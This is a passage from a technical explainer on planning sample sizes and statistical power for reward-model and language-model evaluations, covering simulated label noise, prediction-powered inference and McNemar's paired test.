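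7. Count the share of repetitions in which the test rejected the null hypothesis. That share is the estimated power.

If the power is too low, the researcher raises n and starts again. With 10,000 repetitions and a power near 80%, the standard error of the power estimate is 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 repetitions it is 1.3 points, which is precise enough for most planning.

Repeating the whole procedure without the failure (with c at 0.48 in the example) shows whether the test rejects in more than the allowed 5% of repetitions. In the length example, a researcher who sets the bar with the normal curve would count 184 or fewer right answers out of 225 as a shortfall. Exact coin-toss probabilities give this test a power of 82%, but also a false alarm rate of 6.3% for healthy models. Lowering the bar to 183 reduces false alarms to 4.4% and power to 77%. The gap between the normal curve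 and the exact probabilities shrinks in larger tests. Sabr Research ran 40,000 simulated tests of 85% against 87% with 4,724 items per model, and found a power of 80.2%, compared with 80.0% from the formula.

Planting a failure in a trained reward model takes more work than changing a number in a formula. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different shares of the training labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. A researcher who plants a failure this way doesn't know in advance how far accuracy will drop, but can measure the drop on a very large set of simulated comparisons before deciding how small the real test can be.

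The hardest step is choosing what size of failure to assume. Card and colleagues recommend computing power for a range of sizes instead of relying on one guess. They also warn against calculating a test's power afterward from the observed difference, which adds no information beyond the p-value. They give a second warning against adding comparisons until the result is significant, because this always succeeds eventually, even when there is no real difference. Simulated comparisons are so easy to generate that this second mistake is easy to make.

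### How the practice reached language research

Card and colleagues brought this kind of planning to language research in 2020, when, by their account, the field had largely ignored statistical power. They examined claims of progress on GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test items, they estimated that a new model had to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points for a test to have 80% power. The average claimed improvement was 0.57 points. On WNLI, which has 147 items, the figures were 5.26 and 1.72 points. They estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements came from tests with enough power.

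Those estimates are approximate because they rest on a regression that predicts how often a new model agrees with an old one, but the shortfalls on the smallest tasks are large. Machine translation tests were somewhat better, and a typical one with 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

The human ratings they studied are closer to preference comparisons. They collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 or fewer items. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. In simulations with realistic differences between raters and between items, this design could reliably detect only large effects, of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

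They also measured how much tests with low power overstate differences. In one example, two models give the same result on 90% of items and differ in accuracy by two points. A test of 500 items has about 25% power, and its significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

Some recent papers report the smallest effects their tests can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, reports that its 322 test items can distinguish its five best fine-tuned systems only if they differ by at least 3.6 points, and the largest gap between them is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items, so the paper doesn't rank systems by language. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations to find the smallest effects that a study of 79 language models and 80 shared items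 could detect. Its data were already complete, but it avoided the first misuse that Card and colleagues describe by simulating a range of possible effects instead of using the observed one.

### Rare but serious errors

Some mistakes are serious enough that a team wants to know about them even if they barely affect accuracy. For example, a reward model might score instructions for making a poison above a refusal. If it does this in 1% of the relevant comparisons, an ordinary accuracy test will not detect the problem, so the natural plan is to collect enough comparisons to see at least one such error.

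If errors occur independently at a rate r, the chance that n comparisons contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must be no more than 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If a reward model fails on 1% of independent comparisons, a team needs 299 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the failure rate, not the inverse square, because the team only has to see one failure rather than measure a small difference between two large rates.

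A team that runs 299 comparisons and sees no error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it has learned little about whether the rate is below 0.1%.

A test that allows no errors can reject an acceptable reward model. A model with an error rate of 0.1% will make at least one error in 299 comparisons about 26% of the time. A team that would accept a 0.1% error rate but not 1% can run a longer test and allow one error, which takes 473 comparisons to give the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Allowing two errors takes 628 comparisons.

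It takes about 225 comparisons to detect the planted length bias through its effect on accuracy, but far more to see the faulty model make a serious error. Most of the added mistakes occur when the two outputs are nearly equal in quality. If a serious error means picking the wrong output when the true difference is more than two standard deviations, the faulty model makes one in roughly every 15,000 comparisons, so it would take about 46,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

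These counts include only comparisons in which the error could occur, so an error confined to medical prompts takes 299 medical comparisons.

### Why "no significant shortfall" is not a pass

An accuracy test that finds no significant shortfall does not show that the model meets the requirement. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* gives a similar example from semiconductor manufacturing. A factory changes its process, tests 200 wafers and finds 26 defective, or 13%, against a historical rate of at most 10%. The difference is 1.41 standard errors, short of the 1.645 needed for significance. NIST at one point describes such a result as validating the hypothesis of no degradation, which is too strong, but acknowledges at the end that the new process may be worse. If the true defect rate were 13%, a test of 200 wafers would detect the change less than half the time.

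Treating a non-significant result as a pass also lets a developer improve a bad model's chance of passing by testing it on fewer comparisons. Suppose a team requires 75% accuracy and a reward model has 65%. In a test of 20 comparisons, the shortfall is significant at the 5% level only if the model gets 11 or fewer right, so the model passes 76% of the time. Lee makes a similar point about votes between models: an inconclusive result is no evidence that two models are equally good, because there may have been too few votes.

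To show that a model is good enough, the team has to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the model is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The name comes from drug trials, where a new treatment may only need to be not much worse than the old one. The team first chooses a margin m, the largest shortfall in accuracy it would accept. The null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is p₀ − m or lower, and the model passes only if its measured accuracy is significantly above that level.

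The sample-size formula carries over with the null hypothesis moved to the margin:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_m q_m} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1q_1}}{p_1-p_m}\right)^2, \qquad p_m = p_0 - m$$

With a requirement of 75% and a margin of three points, p_m is 72%. If the model's true accuracy is exactly 75%, the team needs 1,352 comparisons for an 80% chance that the model passes. To pass, the model must get at least 1,001 of them right, or just over 74%. If its true accuracy is 78%, 329 comparisons are enough, because the model is further from the unacceptable level. With a margin of one point, the team would need about 11,800 comparisons for a model at exactly 75%.

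The team can get the same result as the test above from a confidence interval calculated with Wilson's formula. A model passes at the one-sided 5% level if the lower end of its 90% interval is above 72%, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

The team has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because a wide enough margin would let almost any model pass. If 75% is a strict minimum, the margin is zero and the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is 75% or lower. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 75% would then fail 95% of the time, however many comparisons the team collected, so developers would have to aim somewhat above 75%.

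In the length example, a team might want to show that a healthy model, with 85.6% accuracy, is better than the faulty one, with 79.5%. Setting the null hypothesis at 79.5% gives a sample size of 245, only slightly more than the 225 comparisons needed to detect the failure, so a team that collects 245 can run both tests on the same data. If the measured accuracy is significantly below 85.6% and significantly above 79.5%, the model is less accurate than the healthy one but more accurate than one with the planted failure.

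## How noise in the simulated labels raises the number

The planted failure, a reward model that gives too much weight to length, takes about 225 comparisons to detect if every label follows the true reward. Many simulated labellers are programmed to make mistakes because human labellers make them. A researcher can make up for random mistakes with more comparisons, but not for mistakes that always favour the same kind of output.

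### Kinds of simulated labeller

The simplest labeller is an oracle, which always picks the output with the higher true reward. It is the most common choice in preference-based reinforcement learning, according to *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* still used one in 2026. Metcalf and colleagues compared the oracle with people, 50 of whom judged each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure. Policies trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well until the last round of feedback. After that round, on the standing-up task, the oracle's policies averaged 96% of the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward, and the people's policies averaged 61%. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the gap to people finding it hard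 to choose once the clips came close to the target behaviour.

Bradley-Terry sampling imitates that difficulty. The labeller draws each label at random, using the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the two true rewards, so it often gets close calls wrong and rarely gets clear ones wrong. Lee and colleagues included such a labeller in *B-Pref*, along with several that depart from the oracle in one respect each:

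- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of the labels at random.
- The myopic teacher multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. A reward 20 steps before the end counts for only 12% of its value.
- The skipping teacher refuses to compare two clips if both have a low total reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two totals are close.

*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, reuses these definitions. The last two teachers give no wrong labels, but they change which comparisons count. In the length example, if the labeller sets aside every pair whose true rewards differ by less than half a standard deviation, the healthy model's accuracy on the remaining pairs is 96.2% instead of 85.6%. A requirement written for all pairs would then be far too lenient.

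All these labellers add up the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regret instead. Its example is two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the car loses points only for the scrape within the clips, but the second has less regret. Regret also predicted the choices of the paper's human subjects better than summed reward did. Summed reward was nevertheless the most common assumption in April 2026, according to the latest version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues. The choice between the two rules matters less for chatbots, because most training treats a whole answer as a single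 step, and the rules then largely coincide.

For text, the labeller is often a "gold" reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used. They chose the oracle rule after finding that sampled labels gave noisier results, but newer work has used sampling. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) varied how sharply the labeller responds to a difference in reward, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and tried both rules on the same 300,000 comparisons.

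A general-purpose language model can also label the comparisons, following instructions instead of a reward function. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). But its labels varied too little, and policies trained on them didn't over-optimise the way policies trained on human labels did. The final simulator uses 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, and flips 25% of the training labels at random.

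### Random flips

Suppose a labeller follows the true reward but then flips each label with probability η, whatever the outputs are. A reward model with true accuracy a agrees with the label in two cases: it is right and the label is intact, or it is wrong and the label is flipped. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

When 20% of the simulated labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores 80% and a model that guesses still scores 50%. Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 here. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², or 2.8. Distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from guessing takes 196 comparisons with clean labels and about 545 with this much noise.

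For more accurate models, the increase is larger. In the length example, 20% flips lower the healthy model's measured accuracy from 85.6% to 71.4% and the faulty model's from 79.5% to 67.7%. The gap falls from 6.1 points to 3.7, which by itself would raise 225 comparisons to about 625. But accuracies closer to 50% also have a larger variance, p(1 − p), and the full formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.452 + 0.842 \times 0.468}{0.0368}\right)^2 \approx 960$$

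| Labels flipped | Healthy model measures | Faulty model measures | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 225 |
| 5% | 82.1% | 76.6% | 320 |
| 10% | 78.5% | 73.6% | 460 |
| 20% | 71.4% | 67.7% | 960 |
| 25% | 67.8% | 64.8% | 1,460 |
| 30% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 2,390 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 55.9% | 10,100 |

These numbers assume that the team lowers its required accuracy to account for the flipped labels. If it still required 85.6% with 20% of labels flipped, even a perfect model would fail. The team can instead correct the measured accuracy by subtracting the flip rate η and dividing by 1 − 2η. A score of 70% on 1,000 comparisons then becomes 83.3%, and the half-width of the confidence interval grows from 2.8 points to 4.7. This correction requires the right value of η, which the team knows in a simulation. If the true flip rate were 15%, the same score would correspond to 78.6%.

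Flipped labels interfere most with detecting rare, serious errors. With clean labels, 299 comparisons without a mistake establish that the error rate is below 1%. If 1% of the labels are flipped, a perfect reward model appears to make about three mistakes in 299 comparisons, and it appears to make none only 5% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues left the flips out of their evaluation, reasoning that uniform noise doesn't change how models rank. This is true on average because the formula above preserves the order of any two accuracies when η is below 50%. But in a finite test, flips can still change the order by chance. The evaluation has 805 instructions, enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within 3.5 points. With 25% flips, that margin would have been 6.9 points after conversion.

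### Errors on close calls

Under Bradley-Terry sampling, even the true reward function disagrees with some of the labels, because the labeller sometimes picks the worse output. No reward model can be expected to match the labels more often than the true reward function does, so that rate of agreement is the accuracy ceiling. In Aouad and colleagues' data, 33.6% of the sampled labels differed from the noiseless ones, which put the ceiling at about 66.4%. Sun and colleagues' error rates imply ceilings between 62% and 95%. A measured accuracy of 65% could therefore come from an excellent reward model or a poor one, and readers need to know the ceiling to interpret a published figure.

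The flip formula doesn't fit this kind of noise, because the errors are concentrated on the close calls, where reward models also make most of their mistakes. The length example shows what changes. Bradley-Terry sampling is equivalent to adding random noise to the true difference T and labelling by the sign of the result. If a normal curve replaces the formula's very similar logistic one, the arcsine formula applies again:

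$$\text{measured accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(\rho\lambda)}{\pi}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\lambda}{\pi}$$

As before, ρ is the correlation between the true and learned differences. λ is the correlation between the true difference and the noisy difference that decides the label. A λ of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 80%, the same as flipping 20% of the labels. The healthy model now scores 76.0% and the faulty one 72.4%, and it takes about 920 comparisons to detect the failure.

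That is close to the 960 for random flips, but the measured accuracies are several points higher. A team that mistook one kind of noise for the other would convert the faulty model's measured 72.4% into a true accuracy of 87.3% instead of the correct 79.5%, and would wrongly pass the model if the requirement were 85.6%.

With the 66.4% ceiling in Aouad and colleagues' data, the healthy and faulty models would score 64.6% and 62.9%, and a test would need about 4,800 comparisons to tell them apart.

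### Scoring against the known probability

In a simulation, the researcher can avoid most of this increase. The simplest way is to train the reward model on noisy labels and test it on clean ones, which brings the number back to 225. This test measures how well the model ranks outputs by true reward. If the claim is instead about agreement with a fallible judge, the definition of success should include the noise, but the researcher still doesn't need to sample the test labels.

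Suppose the simulated judge would choose output A 70% of the time. An ordinary test draws one label and gives the reward model 1 or 0. The researcher can instead give the model 0.7 if it scores A higher and 0.3 if it scores B higher. The average over many comparisons is the same, because 0.7 is exactly what the model would earn on average from sampled labels. The variance is smaller:

$$\text{variance with sampled labels} = \text{variance of the expected scores} + \text{average of } w(1-w)$$

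Here w is the judge's probability of choosing A. The last term is the variance from drawing the labels, and scoring against w removes it. With the 80% ceiling, this term makes up about three quarters of the healthy model's variance. Without it, detecting the planted failure takes about 250 comparisons instead of 920.

The researcher can go further and subtract each comparison's own ceiling. If w is 0.7, the best possible score is 0.7, so a model that picks A loses nothing and a model that picks B loses 0.4. This removes the variation that comes from some comparisons being closer than others. The healthy model loses 4.0 points on average and the faulty model 7.6, and about 110 comparisons are enough to detect the difference. That is fewer than with clean labels, because a mistake on a near-tie hardly counts and most of the healthy model's mistakes are on near-ties. (Most individual losses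 are zero, so the normal curve is a rough guide at this size, and a simulated power check is worthwhile.)

Known probabilities also help with calibration tests, but the researcher knows them only when a formula generates the labels. A person or a language model gives a label without its probability, so the researcher can only estimate it by asking for more labels.

### More labels or more comparisons

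A researcher with a fixed number of labels can collect several on each comparison or one on each of a larger set. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulation to study the general form of this choice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted probability distributions to datasets in which five people rated each text for offensiveness or toxicity, then used the distributions to generate new ratings for any number of items and raters. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and a second drew from a distorted version. They then measured how reliably a test could tell the two models apart, typically with 10,000 repetitions per estimate.

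For many common measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few. For mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's rating and the people's), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Homan and colleagues conclude that a reliable test can take 25,000 to 50,000 annotations, far more than most test sets have. They found that, for a fixed total number of annotations, as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile.

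The result was the opposite for a measure called Wins, the share of items on which one model comes closer than the other to the average of people's ratings. More items with fewer responses each gave the stronger test, because a few extra ratings shift an item's average slightly but seldom change which model is closer.

Pairwise accuracy, like Wins, gives a yes-or-no result for each item, and the variance formula above also supports adding comparisons rather than labels per comparison. Extra labels on the same comparison reduce only the variance from drawing labels, while new comparisons reduce both parts of the variance. With the 80% ceiling, 920 labels spread over 184 comparisons, five on each, give about twice the variance of 920 comparisons with one label each. Repeated labels make sense if new comparisons are scarce, or if the researcher wants to know how often judges disagree. Homan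 and colleagues' figures of 25 raters or 50,000 annotations shouldn't be applied to pairwise accuracy, because they come from numerical ratings and depend on how badly the second model was distorted.

### Errors that all point the same way

Averaging over more comparisons works only if the labeller's errors are independent of the reward model's. A labeller that overvalues length, choosing by T + 0.75N instead of the true reward T, is wrong 20.5% of the time, about as often as the labeller with 20% random flips. The planted failure is the same bias, so the faulty reward model agrees with this labeller on every comparison. The healthy model agrees with it on 93.9% of comparisons, and a perfect reward model on only 79.5%.

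The test therefore ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. A small test might do so by a narrow margin, and a large one would give the same wrong order with a very narrow confidence interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling comparisons, not the bias, which is the same in every sample.

*B-Pref*'s myopic teacher makes systematic errors too, since it always undervalues the start of a clip. Regret labels also introduce systematic errors in a test that compares summed rewards. A reward model that had learned the true reward perfectly would still be marked wrong on the brick-wall comparison, and more comparisons would not raise its score. Computing the model's preferences by the same rule as the labels fixes this.

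When a language model does the labelling, nobody has a formula to check the rule against. An agreement rate isn't enough either, because GPT-4's 65% agreement with humans in *AlpacaFarm* would be the same whether the disagreements were random or mostly favoured long answers. To find out which, a researcher needs some human labels on the same comparisons.

### Correcting a biased labeller with human labels

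Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out its variance for a language model that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Applied to pairwise accuracy, it goes as follows:

1. Have the language model label n comparisons, and compute the reward model's accuracy against those labels, p̂.
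2. Have people label a separate random sample of m comparisons from the same population, and have the language model label them too.
3. On that sample, compute the reward model's accuracy against each set of labels. The difference is an estimate of the language model's bias.
4. Subtract this difference from p̂.

In symbols, let Ŷ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the language model on a comparison and Y be 1 if it agrees with the person. The estimate is

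$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

On average this equals θ, the accuracy against human labels, however biased the language model is. Its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D-(p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

where p is the true accuracy against the language model's labels and D is the share of comparisons on which the language model and the person disagree. (Chen and colleagues write D in terms of the judge's error rates on the two kinds of item.)

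Suppose a reward model has 75% accuracy against human labels and 79% against labels from a language model, which differ from the human labels on 9% of comparisons. With 10,000 machine labels alone, the 95% interval would run from about 78.2% to 79.8%, which excludes the correct value of 75%. With 300 human labels alone, the interval's half-width would be 4.9 points. Combining the two sets gives an interval centred on the correct value with a half-width of 3.5 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 600 of them. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so another 10,000 machine labels would hardly help.

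Human labels alone give a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, so the method reduces the number of human labels needed only if D is below roughly θ(1 − θ), which is 19% at 75% accuracy. At the 35% disagreement that Dubois and colleagues measured, the combined estimate would usually be less precise than the human labels alone, since θ(1 − θ) is never more than 25%. D is also too high for the length-biased labeller. If people follow the true reward, the method corrects the healthy model's score from 93.9% to 85.6% on average, but it needs about 60% more human labels than a test without machine labels. PPI++, a 2024 refinement, reduces this problem by estimating from the data how much weight to give the machine labels, with poor labels getting little weight.

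The correction also requires the human-labeled comparisons to be a random sample. If people label only the easy comparisons, or only one kind of prompt, the sample measures the language model's bias on those comparisons, and its bias on the rest goes uncorrected.

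## Comparing two reward models on the same comparisons

The tests so far have compared one reward model with a fixed standard, such as chance or a required accuracy. Researchers more often want to know which of two reward models is more accurate. If each model has its own test set, one may look better because its set happens to contain more easy comparisons. If both models score the same comparisons, an easy set raises both accuracies, and most of the luck cancels in the difference between them.

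A paired test benefits from this cancellation because it uses both models' results on each comparison, while an unpaired test uses only their overall accuracies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model testing, recommends paired tests wherever feasible because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Counting the disagreements

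Suppose reward models A and B each score the same 200 comparisons, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 70%. The 170 comparisons on which both were right or both were wrong add the same amount to each score. The five-point gap comes entirely from the 30 discordant comparisons, of which A was right on 20 and B on 10, a difference of (20 − 10)/200.

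If the two models were equally accurate, each discordant comparison would be equally likely to favour either one. The question is then how often 30 tosses of a fair coin would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly. This is McNemar's test, published in 1947. With b and c for the two discordant counts, the approximate version is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here z = 10/√30 = 1.83 and the p-value is 0.068. An unpaired test of the same accuracies gives z = 1.12 and a p-value of 0.26.

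A small gap can therefore be highly significant if the disagreements are few and mostly go one way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to look for hidden biases in language models that approve or reject loan applications. Changing a mention of the applicant's religion moved one model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, but the p-value was below one in a million. Those figures imply that only about 350 decisions changed.

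Each pairwise comparison has only two possible answers, so if neither model gives tied scores, one is right and the other wrong exactly when they pick different outputs. A researcher can therefore count these discordant comparisons before labelling any, and needs to label only those to compare the models. In the example, 30 labels would have been enough to compute the five-point gap and its p-value, though not either model's accuracy.

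### Exact and approximate versions

With few discordant comparisons, the versions of the test can disagree. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with eight discordant pairs that split seven to one. If A had won seven discordant comparisons and B one, the calculations would be the same:

| Version | Calculation | p-value |
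|---|---|---|
| Approximate | (7 − 1)/√8 = 2.12 | 0.034 |
| With continuity correction | (7 − 1 − 1)/√8 = 1.77 | 0.077 |
| Exact | 2 × (8 + 1)/256 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.070 − 8/256 | 0.039 |

The exact version uses coin-toss probabilities. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, eight have seven heads and one has eight. Doubling their combined share accounts for equally lopsided results in the other direction. The mid-p version then subtracts the probability of the observed split.

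Fagerland and colleagues calculated false alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true probabilities, using samples of 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% significance level, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, but staying that far below 5% reduces its power. The approximate test's rate reached 5.4%, and the mid-p test's stayed just under 5%. They recommend the mid-p test, or the approximate test if rates slightly above 5% are acceptable.

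The exact test needs at least six discordant comparisons to reach p < 0.05, whatever the size of the test set, because five that all favour A give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031. For example, Ma and colleagues measured two reward models at 66.7% and 66.1% on 767 arts comparisons. These scores differ by a net total of about five right answers, so no pattern of disagreement could make the gap significant in an exact test.

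Six discordant comparisons, where the two models disagree, are enough to detect a difference only if one model wins them all. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models for unfairness, gives the split needed for 80% power. With six discordant comparisons, one side must have a 96% chance of winning each, and with 20 it must have an 80% chance. Detecting a three-to-one advantage takes about 30 discordant comparisons, which requires a test set of about 300 if the models disagree on a tenth of it.

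*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies the six-item rule to a test of AI agents on 60 tasks and gives a minimum detectable effect of ten points, because six tasks are 10% of 60. The usual definition requires 80% power, but if a change truly fixed 10% of tasks and broke none, the test would detect it only 56% of the time. The test would detect a change that fixed 5% of tasks 7.9% of the time, according to the paper, and would need 157 tasks to detect it with 80% power.

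All versions of McNemar's test assume independent comparisons. When there are several comparisons per prompt, the clustered standard error can also be used on paired differences. The choice of test changed the result in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), which compares two text-embedding models by how often each ranks an option matching a participant's preferences above a distractor. On four small datasets, McNemar's test on the individual rankings was significant, while a test with one accuracy per participant was not. The paper attributes the non-significant result to the second test's low power. But rankings for the same participant may be correlated, which would make the first test's p-values too small.

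### The number of shared comparisons

For planning, let D be A's result on a comparison minus B's. It is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the accuracy gap δ. The average of D² is the discordant share d, because D² is 1 on every discordant comparison and 0 on the rest. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = d - \delta^2$$

The average of D over n independent comparisons has a standard error of √(Var(D)/n). For a two-sided test at level α with power 1 − β, the gap must span z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β of these standard errors, for the same reason as in the test of a single model. Solving for n gives the required number of shared comparisons:

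$$N^* = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\operatorname{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

At a 5% level and 80% power, the z values add up to 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.80, and the square is 7.85. For a test set whose size is already fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect:

$$\delta_{\min} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{n}} \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The variance can also be written in terms of the two accuracies and the correlation ρ_AB between the models' right-or-wrong results:

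$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = p_Aq_A + p_Bq_B - 2\rho_{AB}\sqrt{p_Aq_A\,p_Bq_B}$$

Kotawala (2026) works an example in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* with two models whose accuracies are 65% and 60% and whose correlation is 0.30. The variances of their individual scores are 0.2275 and 0.24. Adding these and subtracting the correlation term, 2 × 0.30 × 0.2337 = 0.1402, gives a variance of 0.3273 for the difference. The required number of shared comparisons, N*, is therefore 7.85 × 0.3273/0.05², or 1,028. With separate test sets the correlation term disappears, and each model needs about 1,470 comparisons, or about 2,940 in total.

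The correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a discordant share of 33%. A alone is right on 19% of comparisons, B alone on 14%.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake. Some power calculators use Cohen's h, a transformed difference between two accuracies, and give 736 comparisons for this example. That figure allows for the sampling error of only one model, so it suits a comparison with a fixed target. A user who knows that pairing helps might multiply it by 1 − 0.30 and get 515, half the correct number. With 515 comparisons, the test would detect the five-point gap only about half the time. According to Kotawala, Cohen's 1988 textbook formula and two widely used programs, G\*Power and the pwr package for R, lead to this error, though the paper doesn't claim that published evaluations have made it. Users can check their calculator by running this example through it first, since one set up for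 two separate samples should return about 1,470.

### How the discordant share changes the answer

Two reward models with accuracies of 65% and 60% might disagree on anywhere from 5% to 75% of comparisons. The number of comparisons required, N*, is almost proportional to this share. The table gives N* at a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Discordant share | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
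|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 974 | 3,917 |
| 10% | 307 | 1,955 | 7,842 |
| 20% | 621 | 3,917 | 15,690 |
| 40% | 1,248 | 7,842 | 31,388 |

Distinguishing a reward model with 85% accuracy from one with 87% takes 4,724 comparisons per model if each model is tested on a separate sample. If both are tested on the same comparisons and disagree on 10% of them, 1,955 comparisons are enough.

The accuracy gap between two models can't exceed the share of comparisons on which they disagree, and it equals that share only when the same model is right in every disagreement. This happens with the planted length bias, because the faulty model differs from the healthy one only in giving length more weight, so it makes all of the healthy model's mistakes and some of its own. The two disagree on 6.1% of comparisons, and the healthy model is right whenever they do. An exact McNemar test needs 128 shared comparisons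 to tell them apart, while testing them on separate sets takes about 600 per model. Even testing the faulty model alone against a known requirement takes 225. Two real reward models would also make unrelated mistakes, which would raise the number of shared comparisons needed.

Random label flips shrink the gap but don't change the discordant share, because they don't affect which output either model picks. If 20% of labels are flipped, detecting the planted failure takes about 350 shared comparisons instead of 128. Testing the faulty model alone with the same labels took 960 comparisons.

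*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for researchers who haven't measured the discordant share. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, Var(D) was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results and would lower the 1,028 comparisons above to about 735. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model near 50% accuracy needs an 11-point lead for significance in an unpaired test, but only an 8-point lead in a paired one.

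Part of the variance that Wang measured comes from language models giving different answers to the same question on different attempts. Most reward models that output a number give nearly the same score every time. But a language model that writes out a verdict does vary between attempts, and averaging several attempts reduces this variation. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

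The discordant share also depends on the test data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on unfamiliar data. They diverged more if they started from different pretrained language models. A share measured on familiar prompts could therefore be far too low for a test on new ones. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so the safest way to estimate the share is to run both models on a sample of the test comparisons.

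The two leading models on *RewardBench 2* have average scores of 84.1% and 82.1%. Because small categories count as much as large ones in the average, the benchmark's 1,865 prompts give only about as much precision as 1,140 equally weighted prompts. The two-point gap is therefore significant at the 5% level if the models disagree on less than roughly 12% of prompts, but not if they disagree on 20%.

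When two systems are very similar, a small test set may be unable to separate them at all. *PolyRoute*'s five best systems disagree with each other on only 3.6% of items, on average, so to reach the benchmark's minimum detectable effect of 3.6 points, one system would have to win practically every disagreement. (The paper uses a 1% significance level, which raises the constant 2.80 to 3.42.)

Samples of a few hundred items also don't reliably show which system is ahead. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared two ways of choosing video frames for a question-answering model. On 200 questions, only the new method was right on 22 and only the old one on 15, a gain of 3.5 points. With these 37 discordant questions, the minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. On all 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points and still not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random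 subsets of 200 questions from the 900. The new method was behind in 35.8% of them and level in others.

### Kotawala's study of two leaderboards

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to published rankings of language models. Kotawala computed N* for each pair of models from the observed gap and correlation, and called the pair unresolved if the benchmark had fewer than N* questions.

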